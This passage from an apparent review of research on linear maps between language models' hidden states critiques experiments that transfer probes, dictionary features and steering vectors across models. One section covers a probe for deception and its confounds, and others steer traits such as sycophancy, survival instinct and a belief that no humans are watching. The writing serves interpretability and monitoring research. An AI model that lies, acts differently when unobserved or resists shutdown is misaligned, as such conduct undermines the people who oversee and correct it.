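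Source models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed completely, with grades of 1.0 to 1.8. Gemma-3-270M has a grade of 3.40 on its own and 1.06 with the output head of a larger Gemma with the same tokenizer, so most of the loss in quality comes from the mapping. The source's limited capacity, which is Gorbett and Jana's explanation, therefore can't be the only cause.

### The zeros at middle layers

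Gorbett and Jana then repeated the MMLU test between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with maps fitted at earlier layers. At a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth, accuracy was 0% in both directions. One layer before the last, it was 67% from Qwen to Llama and still 0% from Llama to Qwen. At the last layer, it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers, which contradicts the middle-layer results of Chen and colleagues and of Kotama and colleagues.

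The most likely explanation is that the mapped states skipped the target's remaining layers. Gorbett and Jana fitted each map to the target's state at the corresponding middle layer. They describe the evaluation as generation "through the target LM head", as in their main experiments, and mention no step that runs the layers in between. If so, even a perfect map would have given the output head a middle-layer state, which the head was not trained to decode. Pythia's early exits show how much skipping layers degrades the output within a single model.

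The scores also support this explanation. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the system was not producing answers at all, and Gorbett and Jana report that it produced fragments of rare words. Skipped layers would also explain the odd result one layer before the end if Qwen's last layer changes the state more than Llama's does. Gorbett and Jana suggest instead that mapping into Qwen's narrower states loses more information.

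Sending Llama's own middle states straight to Llama's output head would show whether the map causes the zeros. If accuracy is 0% there too, the map is not the cause. Until someone runs this control, the layer sweep is not evidence against linear maps at middle layers, or for the idea that linear maps stop working where the identifiability theorem stops applying.

Gorbett and Jana also state that every map in the sweep fitted its 1.55 million training pairs to machine precision, with a residual of about $10^{-12}$. That residual cannot be the prediction error. An affine map from Qwen to Llama has 3,585 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate, far too few to fit 1.55 million unrelated values exactly. Their pairing rule also makes an exact fit impossible whenever the target model splits a word into more tokens than the source model does. In the earlier "unbelievable" example, the rule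 pairs one input state with two different output states, and no function can return both.

The paper's own results also contradict the claim. In a separate fit from OLMo to Llama, the training loss was between 1.4 and 1.5 with a thousand or more examples. The figure of $10^{-12}$ probably measures the numerical error in solving for the ridge matrix, an error that is tiny even when the map predicts badly.

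The sweep's last-layer scores also differ from those in the main MMLU test. From Qwen to Llama, the score is 70% in the sweep and 68% in the main test. From Llama to Qwen, it is 58% in the sweep and 48% in the main test. Gorbett and Jana don't explain the difference. It could come from different questions, since each test used 100, or from different anchors, since the main experiments fitted maps on either MMLU or Alpaca. In the sweep, each source model keeps exactly the accuracy it has alone, and the asymmetry for this pair disappears.

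### A negative result in Pythia

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested whether one model could help another by passing on its hidden states. States from Pythia-160M were mapped into Pythia-410M, two thirds of the way up each network, while both models read the same passage and question. The questions were multi-hop, meaning that each answer required combining several facts. The linear map looked very accurate, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between mapped and real states and an $R^2$ of 0.88.

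Pythia-410M alone answered 35 of 396 questions correctly. Adding a small amount of the mapped state left the score essentially unchanged, at about 37. Replacing the model's own states with the mapped ones reduced the score to 1. As a check on the procedure, Zhang and Xin also replaced the model's states with exact copies, and the score stayed at 35.

The lack of improvement doesn't show whether the map is accurate. Pythia-410M had already processed the whole passage, and Pythia-160M is a weaker model that had processed no additional text. Even a perfect map would have returned the states that the target already had, leaving the score at 35.

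The replacement experiment failed partly because of how Zhang and Xin trained the map. They used states scaled to length 1, so the map's outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the target model's real states average 68.7. Rescaling the mapped states to the right length raised the score only from 1 to 3. Mapped states from the wrong questions did about as badly, so the later layers could use almost nothing that the map preserved about a particular question.

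Much of the 0.97 cosine may come from a component that all states share, which could explain how it occurs alongside such a failure. In Kotama and colleagues' shared space, 65% of the average squared length came from a component that was the same for every token, so states from unrelated texts would have a cosine of about 0.65 there. Zhang and Xin don't report the cosine between mismatched pairs, which would show how much of the 0.97 comes from a shared component.

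Their result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' stitches, where the Pythia pair was also among the worst. Stitching from the 70M to the 160M model added 0.85 to the loss. When a model answers only 9% of questions correctly, a small drop in accuracy is enough to reach zero.

### Rotation and ridge regression in StateBridge

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that seems to favour rotations over ridge regression. In its system, four copies of one model work on a problem in turn, and each passes a message to the next as vectors instead of text. With Qwen3-4B, an orthogonal Procrustes map gave an average accuracy of 82.4% over five benchmarks, against 74.9% for ridge regression. Most of the gap came from the two programming benchmarks, where the Procrustes map scored 75.9% against 61.5% on one and 82.3% against 63.6% on the other.

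Peng and colleagues use the same model as sender and receiver, so their experiment does not compare maps between models. Their map takes the last-layer states of a message to the model's input space, which contains the token vectors. They refit it for new messages, using each message's last 64 states and the input vectors of the same 64 tokens. With so few pairs and thousands of dimensions, ridge regression with a small penalty can fit the pairs almost exactly. They prove that the map then just returns the input vectors of those 64 tokens, so the receiver gets ordinary text.

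They argue that the rotation avoids this by preserving the distances between the sender's states, but by their own formulas those distances aren't preserved. Before rotating, they whiten both sets of vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction they span. With only 64 vectors in thousands of dimensions, whitening makes every vector equally far from every other, whatever the original distances were.

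With two states, for example, subtracting their average leaves $x$ and $-x$. Whitening scales these to a standard length, and the rotation turns them onto the line through the two tokens' input vectors. Undoing the whitening of the input vectors then moves the states exactly onto those vectors, whatever $x$ was. The same happens with 64 states, apart from the effect of a small regularisation constant.

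Both versions should therefore send the receiver nearly the same thing, so the formulas don't explain the 7.5-point gap. It may come from the strength of the ridge penalty or a detail of the code.

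## Experiments that transfer probes and feature dictionaries

Sadeghi and Becker's test of the two transfer rules moved both probes and steering vectors between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma through maps fitted on the same neutral text, so the two can be compared. Under the correct rules, the probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' performance above chance. The steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 44–93% of the native steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe. Probes therefore seem to transfer more reliably, although part of the gap comes from how the two shares are calculated. A probe can also transfer well without revealing much about the target model.

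### Three model families and two concepts

Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness with 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions. They studied sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews. The anchor texts for the maps included nothing from either dataset.

Their probes are not mean differences. A mean difference ignores how much texts of the same class vary, so it can point along a direction in which true answers differ from each other as much as from false ones. The probes correct for this:

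$$w \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the states within each class. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. A very large $\lambda$ cancels the correction and returns the mean difference. The best probes had a $\lambda$ of one to three times the average within-class variance per coordinate, and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in their own model.

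For a probe transferred from A to B, the share that survives is

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC of the transferred probe in B} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC of B's own probe} - 0.5},$$

and for a steering vector it is

$$\rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\text{effect of the transferred mean difference in B}}{\text{effect of B's own mean difference}},$$

with both effects measured at the same side effect on neutral text. For truthfulness, the effect is the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the likeliest false one. For sentiment, it is the rise in the log-odds of positive over negative words at the end of an unfinished review.

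| Transfer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

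### How large the gap is

An AUROC can't exceed 1, and the native probes are already close to that. Near the ceiling, a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes while its AUROC falls only slightly. A measure without a ceiling is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, this is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

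where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.66. A transferred probe with a third less separation has a $d'$ of 1.77 and an AUROC of 0.895, so it keeps 84% of the AUROC above chance but only 67% of the separation.

On the $d'$ scale, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of their separation. The probes still kept a larger share than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases, made up of all six for truthfulness and three of the six for sentiment. The steering vectors kept the larger share in the other three sentiment cases. The two shares also have no common unit, so keeping 70% of a probe's separation is not equivalent to keeping 70% of a steering vector's effect.

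Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 0.8 for strong transfer and 0.5 for weak transfer before the experiment. Only one case, truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, met their criteria for models that share the probe but not the steering direction. Two sentiment cases, both into Qwen, met the criteria for sharing both. The other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe a tendency in three models, and the 12 overlapping cases can't support a stronger claim.

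The steering share also depends on which direction one transfers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with $\lambda$ at ten times the average within-class variance, which gives a direction between the best probe and the mean difference. Compared with the target's own direction at the same setting, the transferred direction kept most or all of the truthfulness effect in three pairs and 40–50% in the other three. For sentiment, it steered the target more strongly than the transferred mean difference in all six pairs. In Qwen, it also steered more strongly than Qwen's own mean difference, by 10% when it came from LLaMA and 20% when it came from Gemma. Some of the loss in the table therefore comes from using the mean difference rather than from steering in general.

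Another part may come from the maps, which fit the quiz answers and reviews much worse than they fit neutral sentences. A map could distort a concept even if both models represent it in the same way. Refitting the maps on unlabelled quiz answers and steering again would show how much this matters.

A transferred vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet produced 72% and 70% of the effect that Gemma's vector did. Gemma's mean difference lies mostly along directions that have little to do with sentiment, and the transferred vectors probably work because they lack those components. Steering the model and measuring the effect is therefore a better test of a transferred vector than its similarity to the native one.

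### Why a probe can survive a poor map

A probe reduces each state to one number, so only the map's error in that number matters. If the map estimates A's state with an error $e$, the score becomes

$$w^\top \hat{h}_A = w^\top h_A + w^\top e.$$

Map errors at right angles to a linear probe's weight vector $w$ don't affect the probe's scores, however large the errors are. Halving every score keeps the ranking the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Suppose a state has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a map predicts one of them perfectly and returns the average for the rest. The map's $R^2$ is only 0.01, but a probe that reads only that one coordinate gives the same scores as it would on the true state.

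A steering vector has no such protection. Every wrong component of the mapped vector alters the target model's hidden state, and later layers may respond to it. When an experiment holds the side effect fixed, these errors use up part of the permitted change.

A probe can transfer well even when the map between two models explains little of the variation in their hidden states. The map from Gemma's states to LLaMA's explains only 15% of the variation in LLaMA's states on quiz answers, but the truthfulness probe transferred from LLaMA to Gemma with this map kept 89% of the native performance above chance.

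Sudakov and colleagues also showed that a hallucination probe can transfer through a map that fits badly. They trained linear probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to detect when a model's answer is wrong. They then used each of the maps they had compared on retrieval to move another model's states into the probe's space, and scored them there. The ranges below cover their three groups of model pairs.

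| Map | Recall at 1 | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.81–0.85 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Relative depth | 0.69–0.76 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Optimal transport | 0.03–0.04 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Command-V | 0.54–0.63 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Fixed blend by layer similarity | 0.54–0.63 | 0.55–0.60 |

Optimal transport matches the right text only 3–4% of the time, while Command-V does so more than half the time. Yet probes transferred with optimal transport did better than those transferred with Command-V and nearly as well as those transferred with the relative-depth map. MATCHA was best at both matching text and transferring probes, but its lead on probes was small, at only 0.004 for one group of pairs.

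All of these scores are low, so a crude signal such as the topic of the question could account for much of them. The comparison also covers only the maps and includes no probe trained directly on the model under test, so it is unclear whether an AUROC of 0.69 is close to the best a linear probe can achieve on this task or far below it.

### Detecting a property of the text or of the model

A review's sentiment is the same whichever model processes it, so a transferred sentiment probe can succeed as long as both models encode similar facts about the text, such as the presence of the word "terrible". But people who monitor models often want to know about the model itself, such as whether it can answer a question or is about to make a mistake.

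Sadeghi and Becker tested whether probes for what a model knows can be transferred, using 4,000 PopQA questions about both famous and obscure subjects. They collected six answers per question from each model, allowed it to say that it didn't know, and labelled a question "unknown" for that model if none of the six was correct. Transferred probes predicted the target model's own labels with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for native probes. They kept 82–92% of the native separation on the $d'$ scale, a larger share than probes for truthfulness or sentiment kept. Steering with transferred mean differences also raised the rate of "I don't know" on uncertain errors, and the increase was 30–79% of the increase from native ones.

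The transferred probes may detect how obscure a question is rather than whether the target model can answer it. The three models mostly fail on the same questions, so a probe that detected only obscurity would also do well in every model. Their labels agree well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and abstentions make up 68–92% of the "unknown" class. Questions that one model can answer and the other can't would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sadeghi and Becker do not score the transferred probes on those separately.

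Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested disagreements between models using a natural language autoencoder, a more elaborate tool than a probe. One of its two language models writes a short explanation of a hidden state, and the other rebuilds the state from that text alone. Vitenko trained both on Qwen3-1.7B and kept them fixed. Ridge maps then converted the states of two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, into the small model's space and converted the rebuilt states back.

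| States from | Variance recovered through the text | Variance recovered by the maps alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (no maps needed) | 0.63 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The maps cause most of the drop from the small model's 0.63, although Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the text step. The small model's score already includes a text step, so that step can't by itself explain the drop. If explanations kept the same 63% of what the maps preserve, the larger models would score about 0.37 and 0.43, and the measured values are only slightly lower. The explainer therefore works nearly as well on mapped states as on its own model's.

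Recovering a third of the variance could still mean only that both models had processed the same text. To check this, Vitenko took about 964 paragraph breaks in reasoning text for each larger model and measured how likely the small and large models were to express doubt next, for instance with "Wait". If the explanations contain information about the larger model, they should mention doubt more than the small model's explanations do wherever the larger model is more likely than the small one to express it. The rank correlation between these two differences was 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model. The explanations therefore contain mostly information about the text and very little that is specific to the larger model.

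### A deception probe and its length control

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) transferred a probe for deception between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma used the relative coordinates of Moschella and colleagues, with 48 shared anchor prompts, and did not fit a map. The models answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to play a character for whom the truth was false. A probe trained on one model separated the honest from the false answers in another with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98 (mean 0.93).

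However, the two kinds of prompt differ in more than honesty, because the prompts for lies contain a long instruction about a fictional game and the prompts for honest answers are short questions. Nyoma tried to remove the difference in length by padding the honest prompts with filler words. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed or reversed, and from Qwen to Phi-3 the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

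An AUROC near 0 means that the probe gave nearly every honest answer a higher deception score than nearly every lie, so it still separated the two, but in reverse order. The padding had evidently moved Phi-3's honest states a long way in the direction that the probe measures, which would be hard to explain if the probe responded only to deception. Nyoma notes that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding and treats the question as unresolved for that model.

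Padding also leaves the instruction to lie in place, so even the pairs that survived could reflect the instruction rather than the lie. As a partial check, Nyoma trained probes on the role-play prompts and tested them on a bluffing game with different wording, and vice versa. The average AUROC across families was 0.82, so the probe is unlikely to depend entirely on one template. But both templates tell the model to say something false, and a probe that detects such instructions would be of little use against a model that lies without being told to.

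### Why a working probe does not show that the model uses the direction

Suppose a model's hidden state contains two copies of the same fact, $s$ and $r$, and its later layers use only $s$. A probe on $r$ is perfectly accurate, but adding to $r$ does not change the model's output. If another model also has an unused copy, a map fitted on paired states will transfer the probe, because the fit depends on correlations between the two models' states, not on how either model uses them.

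Nyoma tested whether the deception direction affects behaviour, but only in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the direction to honest runs removed the correct answer for all eight test facts, but the replies were incoherent. A question about Mercury, for example, produced "Harmony". When Nyoma counted only plausible false answers as successes, the score fell to 0 of 8, and subtracting the direction from lying runs restored the truth in 0 of 8. The test is very small, and a direction that mostly encodes the fictional game would give the same result. It still shows how easily one could mistake a direction that can be read from the hidden states for one that controls the model.

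Sadeghi and Becker's within-model results support the same point on a larger scale. Near the best setting for probing truthfulness, the probe direction steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best probes at first steered about as well as the mean difference, but directions near the best probe also fell to 22–54% when Sadeghi and Becker used the same prompts for probing and steering. A high transfer score for a probe is therefore evidence that the target model contains the information in a linearly readable form, but a separate steering experiment is needed to show whether the direction affects the model's behavior.

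### Probes and dictionaries within a family

Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. They mapped the larger model's hidden states into the smaller model's space and applied a probe trained on the smaller model. On average, this probe was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model.

They also built sparse probes, which use only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of the whole hidden state. For each task, they picked the 1 to 50 entries whose average activation differed most between the classes, and trained a classifier on those. They then transferred the autoencoder and kept the same entries and classifier. The transferred probes clearly beat random entries on most tasks, but failed on the tasks about code and about natural languages. Retraining the classifier on the same transferred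 entries, with labelled examples from the larger model, raised accuracy to about that of a native dictionary. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

The transferred entries therefore still contain the necessary information about code and languages, but the old classifier no longer fits their activations. The anchors are a likely cause because they come from OpenWebText, which is mostly English prose. Retraining the classifier fixes the problem but requires the labelled data that transfer was meant to make unnecessary.

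A transferred dictionary as a whole is much worse than the original. The table shows how much of the variation in the states each autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and how much the next-token loss rises when its output replaces the real state. The last row is for the larger model's round trip without an autoencoder.

| | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
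| Variation missed, smaller model | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| Variation missed after transfer | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Added loss, smaller model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Added loss after transfer | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Added loss from the round trip alone | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's width partly explains the loss after transfer. Width limits the round trip in the same way, so the loss from the round trip shows how much width can explain. For Gemma, the round trip (0.30) and the autoencoder's original error (0.50) add up to nearly the whole loss after transfer. For Pythia and GPT-2, they add up to only 0.51 and 0.12, while the losses after transfer are 2.16 and 0.96. Losses do not have to add up exactly, but these gaps are too large for width to be the main cause in those two pairs. Either the autoencoder makes larger errors on mapped states than on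 real ones, or the larger model is more sensitive to those errors.

### A head start for training

A transferred dictionary that performs poorly can still be a good starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M from both transferred and random weights. Those that started from transferred weights needed 30–50% fewer arithmetic operations to explain about 90% of the variation, even counting the operations used to fit the map. Their dictionary directions also moved less during training, which suggests that many began near a useful position.

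The saving depends on already having an autoencoder for the smaller model. Training that autoencoder takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, while half of a full run on the larger model takes $6 \times 10^{16}$, so training the small one only to initialise the large one would use more compute than it saves. The method suits developers who want dictionaries for several sizes of one model anyway. For small dictionaries, the map can take more compute than it saves.

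The advantage also shrinks with longer training. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which the error falls as a power of training compute. For Pythia, the exponent was 0.14 with transferred weights and 0.16 with random ones. For GPT-2, the exponents were 0.10 and 0.15. A smaller exponent means slower improvement, so on these fits dictionaries started from random weights would eventually catch up, but the published exponents are rounded too coarsely to estimate when. Dead entries, which never activate, carry over in the transfer, although a standard extra term in the training loss might revive them.

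### Which features transfer

Chen and colleagues then asked which dictionary entries keep their role after transfer. For each entry and each token of a text, they multiplied the entry's activation by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token. They computed this product in both models and correlated the two series. An entry has a high correlation if it activates in the same places and raises the scores of the same next tokens in both models.

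To sort the entries, they had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar and punctuation but replacing its content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Entries active in all six versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. The rest, such as one for food, counted as semantic. The sorting is rough, partly because the rewrites sometimes kept content words.

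Structural features transferred consistently, while semantic features varied widely, with many transferring well and many poorly. The pattern was clearest for GPT-2 and roughly similar for Pythia and Gemma.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their additional dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's dictionary would lack. They also mention that structural entries are active more often and so account for more of the variation in the states, which leads a map trained to reduce squared error to fit them more closely. This would mean that the uneven transfer of semantic entries comes partly from the fitting method and is weaker evidence about the models. Refitting the map with more weight on rare concepts would help to decide between the two explanations.

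A few dictionary entries have a known function inside the model. Chen and colleagues found two in GPT-2 small that write strongly into directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of token, a pattern that earlier work links to the confidence of the model's predictions. Both kept this property after transfer to GPT-2 medium. Another entry switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by making it attend to the first token, which has little effect. After transfer, the entry did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium. However, Chen and colleagues looked for a head that fitted among the more than 200 that come after that layer, which makes the match weaker evidence. They also found a head on which the same entry had the opposite effect.

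## Experiments that transfer steering vectors

Steering is a stricter test of a map than probing, because a transferred steering vector has to change the target model's behavior, while a transferred probe only has to score the model's hidden states. Steering results are also easier to misread, since almost any vector will change a model's output somehow if it is strong enough.

### What a fair test needs

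Suppose a researcher transfers a vector for politeness, and the target model's replies then score higher for politeness than its unsteered replies. This shows that the vector changed the replies, but not that the concept of politeness was responsible. A push in an arbitrary direction might make the replies shorter or vaguer, and a classifier might rate such replies as polite. Steering with a random vector tests for this. Steering with a native vector, computed from the target's own states, shows how large a change to expect.

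All these vectors should have the same side effects on unrelated text, as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison. Matching their lengths is not enough, because a random direction may disturb the model much less than a mean difference of the same length, which makes it too weak a baseline. Another good control is a random source vector passed through the same map as the real one, because a map can shift its outputs toward certain directions regardless of the input.

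Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows how much a result can depend on steering strength. The study keeps vectors in the same model but moves them from ordinary chat to an agent setting, where the model calls tools in a loop. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the effect in the agent setting to the effect in chat ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 as the strength changed. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. The ratio of a transferred vector's effect to a native vector's effect could vary in the same way, so measuring it at one strength is not enough.

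### When the native vector barely works

Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. As Pinto describes it, the main measure was a win rate, the share of cases in which a vector had an effect at the best positive strength for that pair. The win rate was 71.0% for transferred vectors, 68.0% for native vectors, 67.3% for a universal direction and 65.7% for a baseline. The transferred vectors' advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

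The transferred vectors did at least as well as the native ones, but this is weak evidence of complete transfer because the native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. If the baseline is roughly what an ineffective vector would score, a transferred vector that did nothing would also have come within about 2 points of native. Matching scores are evidence of transfer only when the native vector has a clear effect of its own.

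Choosing the best strength for each pair makes the figures even harder to interpret, because the best of several noisy results is biased upwards. Each combination of model and method had between one and four usable strengths. If a win means any improvement over the unsteered model, a useless vector wins half the time at one strength and three quarters of the time with two independent tries. At a fixed strength, the average change for the transferred vectors was −0.004, slightly in the wrong direction. Pinto declines to interpret the gap between the two measures because the variances are unpublished. It is unclear from these figures whether the vectors transferred.

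### Multiple-choice behaviours in Gemma 2

Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B through a map fitted on ten million tokens of general text. They used 13 sets of two-choice questions in which one answer expresses a trait, such as narcissism or a preference for immediate reward. A question's score is the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other. They steered the 9B model with its own vector and, separately, with the transferred one, then correlated the two sets of scores across questions at each steering strength. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for the preference for immediate reward to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching.

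Bello and colleagues conclude that the transferred vectors are about as effective as native ones. But the correlation could be this high even if the two vectors had nothing in common, because both runs use the same model and the same questions, and the questions already have different scores without steering. Suppose the unsteered scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each vector changes them by amounts that vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the changes from one vector are unrelated to those from the other. The correlation between the two runs is then

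$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.92.$$

A uniform shift in the scores also doesn't change a correlation, so the correlation would be the same even if the native vector raised every score by 2 and the transferred one lowered every score by 2.

Bello and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the two runs, which would reveal such a shift. This value was between 0.005 and 0.096, so the scores typically differed by 0.07 to 0.31 logits. That is close agreement only if the native vector moved the scores by much more, for example by 2 logits rather than 0.2. Bello and colleagues report neither the size of the native effect nor results for a random vector on these tasks, so the results are weak evidence of transfer.

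In a smaller experiment, Bello and colleagues fitted a second map that starts from the activations of the 2B model's sparse autoencoder instead of its hidden states. They mapped the autoencoder's features for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French, and used the results to steer the 9B model. This worked better than mapping the same features as directions in the 2B model's hidden state. They attribute the difference to information lost when the features have to be recovered from the hidden state.

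The dog entry's column in the new map also describes how the 9B model's state changes when the 2B model's dog entry is active and the other entries stay the same. This is close to a native vector for the 9B model, with the 2B model's autoencoder labelling the text. It could be a useful way to get labels without extra work, but it depends more on the two models reacting to the same passages than on their hidden states having the same geometry.

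### Response language

Chen and colleagues ran a clearer test, using vectors that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. They computed the vectors from European Parliament proceedings and transferred them in both directions between the 2B and 9B models. They then measured the percentage of replies to 163 prompts that a language detector classified as being in the target language. Without steering, the percentage was 0–1% for every language. The table shows the percentages for eight of the 20 languages and the average over all 20.

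| Language | 2B, native | 2B, transferred from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, transferred from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The German and Spanish vectors clearly transfer, and the Czech and Hungarian ones clearly don't. The experiment has no random-vector control, but this matters less than usual because a random vector is very unlikely to make a model reply in German. The failure to measure side effects is a bigger gap. The detector identifies only the most likely language of a reply, so a reply that repeats one German phrase could count as a success.

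By the averages, transfer into the 9B model keeps about 70% of the native rate, and transfer into the 2B model keeps a little over half. This difference may not mean that transfer works better into the 9B model, because that model's native results look wrong. When the languages are sorted by code, the first seven and the last three have native rates of 24–87%, while the ten in between, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro), have rates of 0–17%. Alphabetical order should not affect the results, so a problem with one batch of runs seems likely.

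The 9B model's French vector produces French 77% of the time when mapped into the 2B model, but only 9% of the time in the 9B model itself, so its direction seems to be fine. Most of the apparent success disappears when the comparison is limited to the ten languages for which the native 9B vectors work. For those languages, native vectors average 58% and transferred ones average 20%.

Chen and colleagues measure transfer for each language as the transferred vector's success rate divided by the native vector's, capped at 1. French and Romanian both score 1 in the 9B model, but Romanian does so because the transferred vector produced Romanian in about 1% of replies and the native vector in none. Their chart of these ratios has clusters near 0 and 1, and part of the cluster near 1 comes from native vectors that failed.

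The failures in the 2B model are more informative, because its native vectors work for every language to some degree. The model replies in Hungarian 72% of the time with its own vector and 6% with the transferred one, so it can write Hungarian, but the transferred vector doesn't point in the right direction. Chen and colleagues found that transfer was better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the source of their anchor inputs. A map fitted on text with almost no Hungarian is unlikely to map the Hungarian direction correctly.

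Chen and colleagues also tried vectors for following instructions about the format of a reply, using the chat versions of the same two models. The transferred vectors never beat the native ones, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. They again suspect that the anchors were a problem, because they computed these vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, after formatting markers that never occur in OpenWebText. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples, so they were noisy before the map added its own errors.

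### A map fitted on output vectors

Lee and colleagues fit a map without running either model. They find the matrix $E$ that best converts one model's output vectors for 100,000 tokens into the other's, then apply $E$ to steering vectors from the middle layers.

Strictly, this is the wrong rule. An output vector $u$ works like a probe, since its dot product with the final state is a token's score. Suppose $u_B = E u_A$ for every token and the two models give the same scores. Then

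$$u_A^\top h_A = u_B^\top h_B = u_A^\top E^\top h_B,$$

and, if the output vectors span the whole space, $h_A = E^\top h_B$. States, and therefore steering vectors, should go from A to B through the inverse of $E^\top$, while $E$ itself is the rule for probes. The two are the same if $E$ is a rotation. $E$ should be close to a rotation (up to scale) within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, where the angles between output vectors agree well, and these are the two families in which Lee and colleagues tested steering. Gemma 2, where the angles agree poorly, would be a harder test.

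Applying a map of output vectors to a middle layer also needs justification. The argument is that each layer adds to the hidden state, so a vector added in the middle is still part of the sum at the end and raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point the same way. A vector for preferring immediate rewards, transferred from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, pointed towards the output vectors for "simpler" and "immediate". This argument explains how the vector's direct effect on word choice can transfer, but not what the vector does through the later layers.

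In the Llama 3 test, Lee and colleagues used vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and survival instinct, and measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour. Over a range of steering strengths, vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B models mostly affected the 8B model much as its own vectors did. They randomised the order of the two answers, so a vector that favoured the letter "a" could not have produced this result. For GPT-2, they subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Transferred vectors and the model's own vectors reduced toxicity by similar amounts in most cases.

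The study compares the transferred vectors with native vectors and unsteered models, but not with random vectors. This omission matters more for toxicity than for the choice between answers, because a vector that garbles the text could also lower its toxicity score. Matching curves over several steering strengths are still better evidence than the correlations between runs in Bello and colleagues' test, because the curves show how much each vector changes the behaviour.

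### A new family without labelled examples

Kim and Han steered Mistral-7B with directions averaged over Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models in their shared coordinates, without labelled examples from Mistral. They compared each transferred vector with a native one and with a random vector of length 1, at two positive and two negative strengths.

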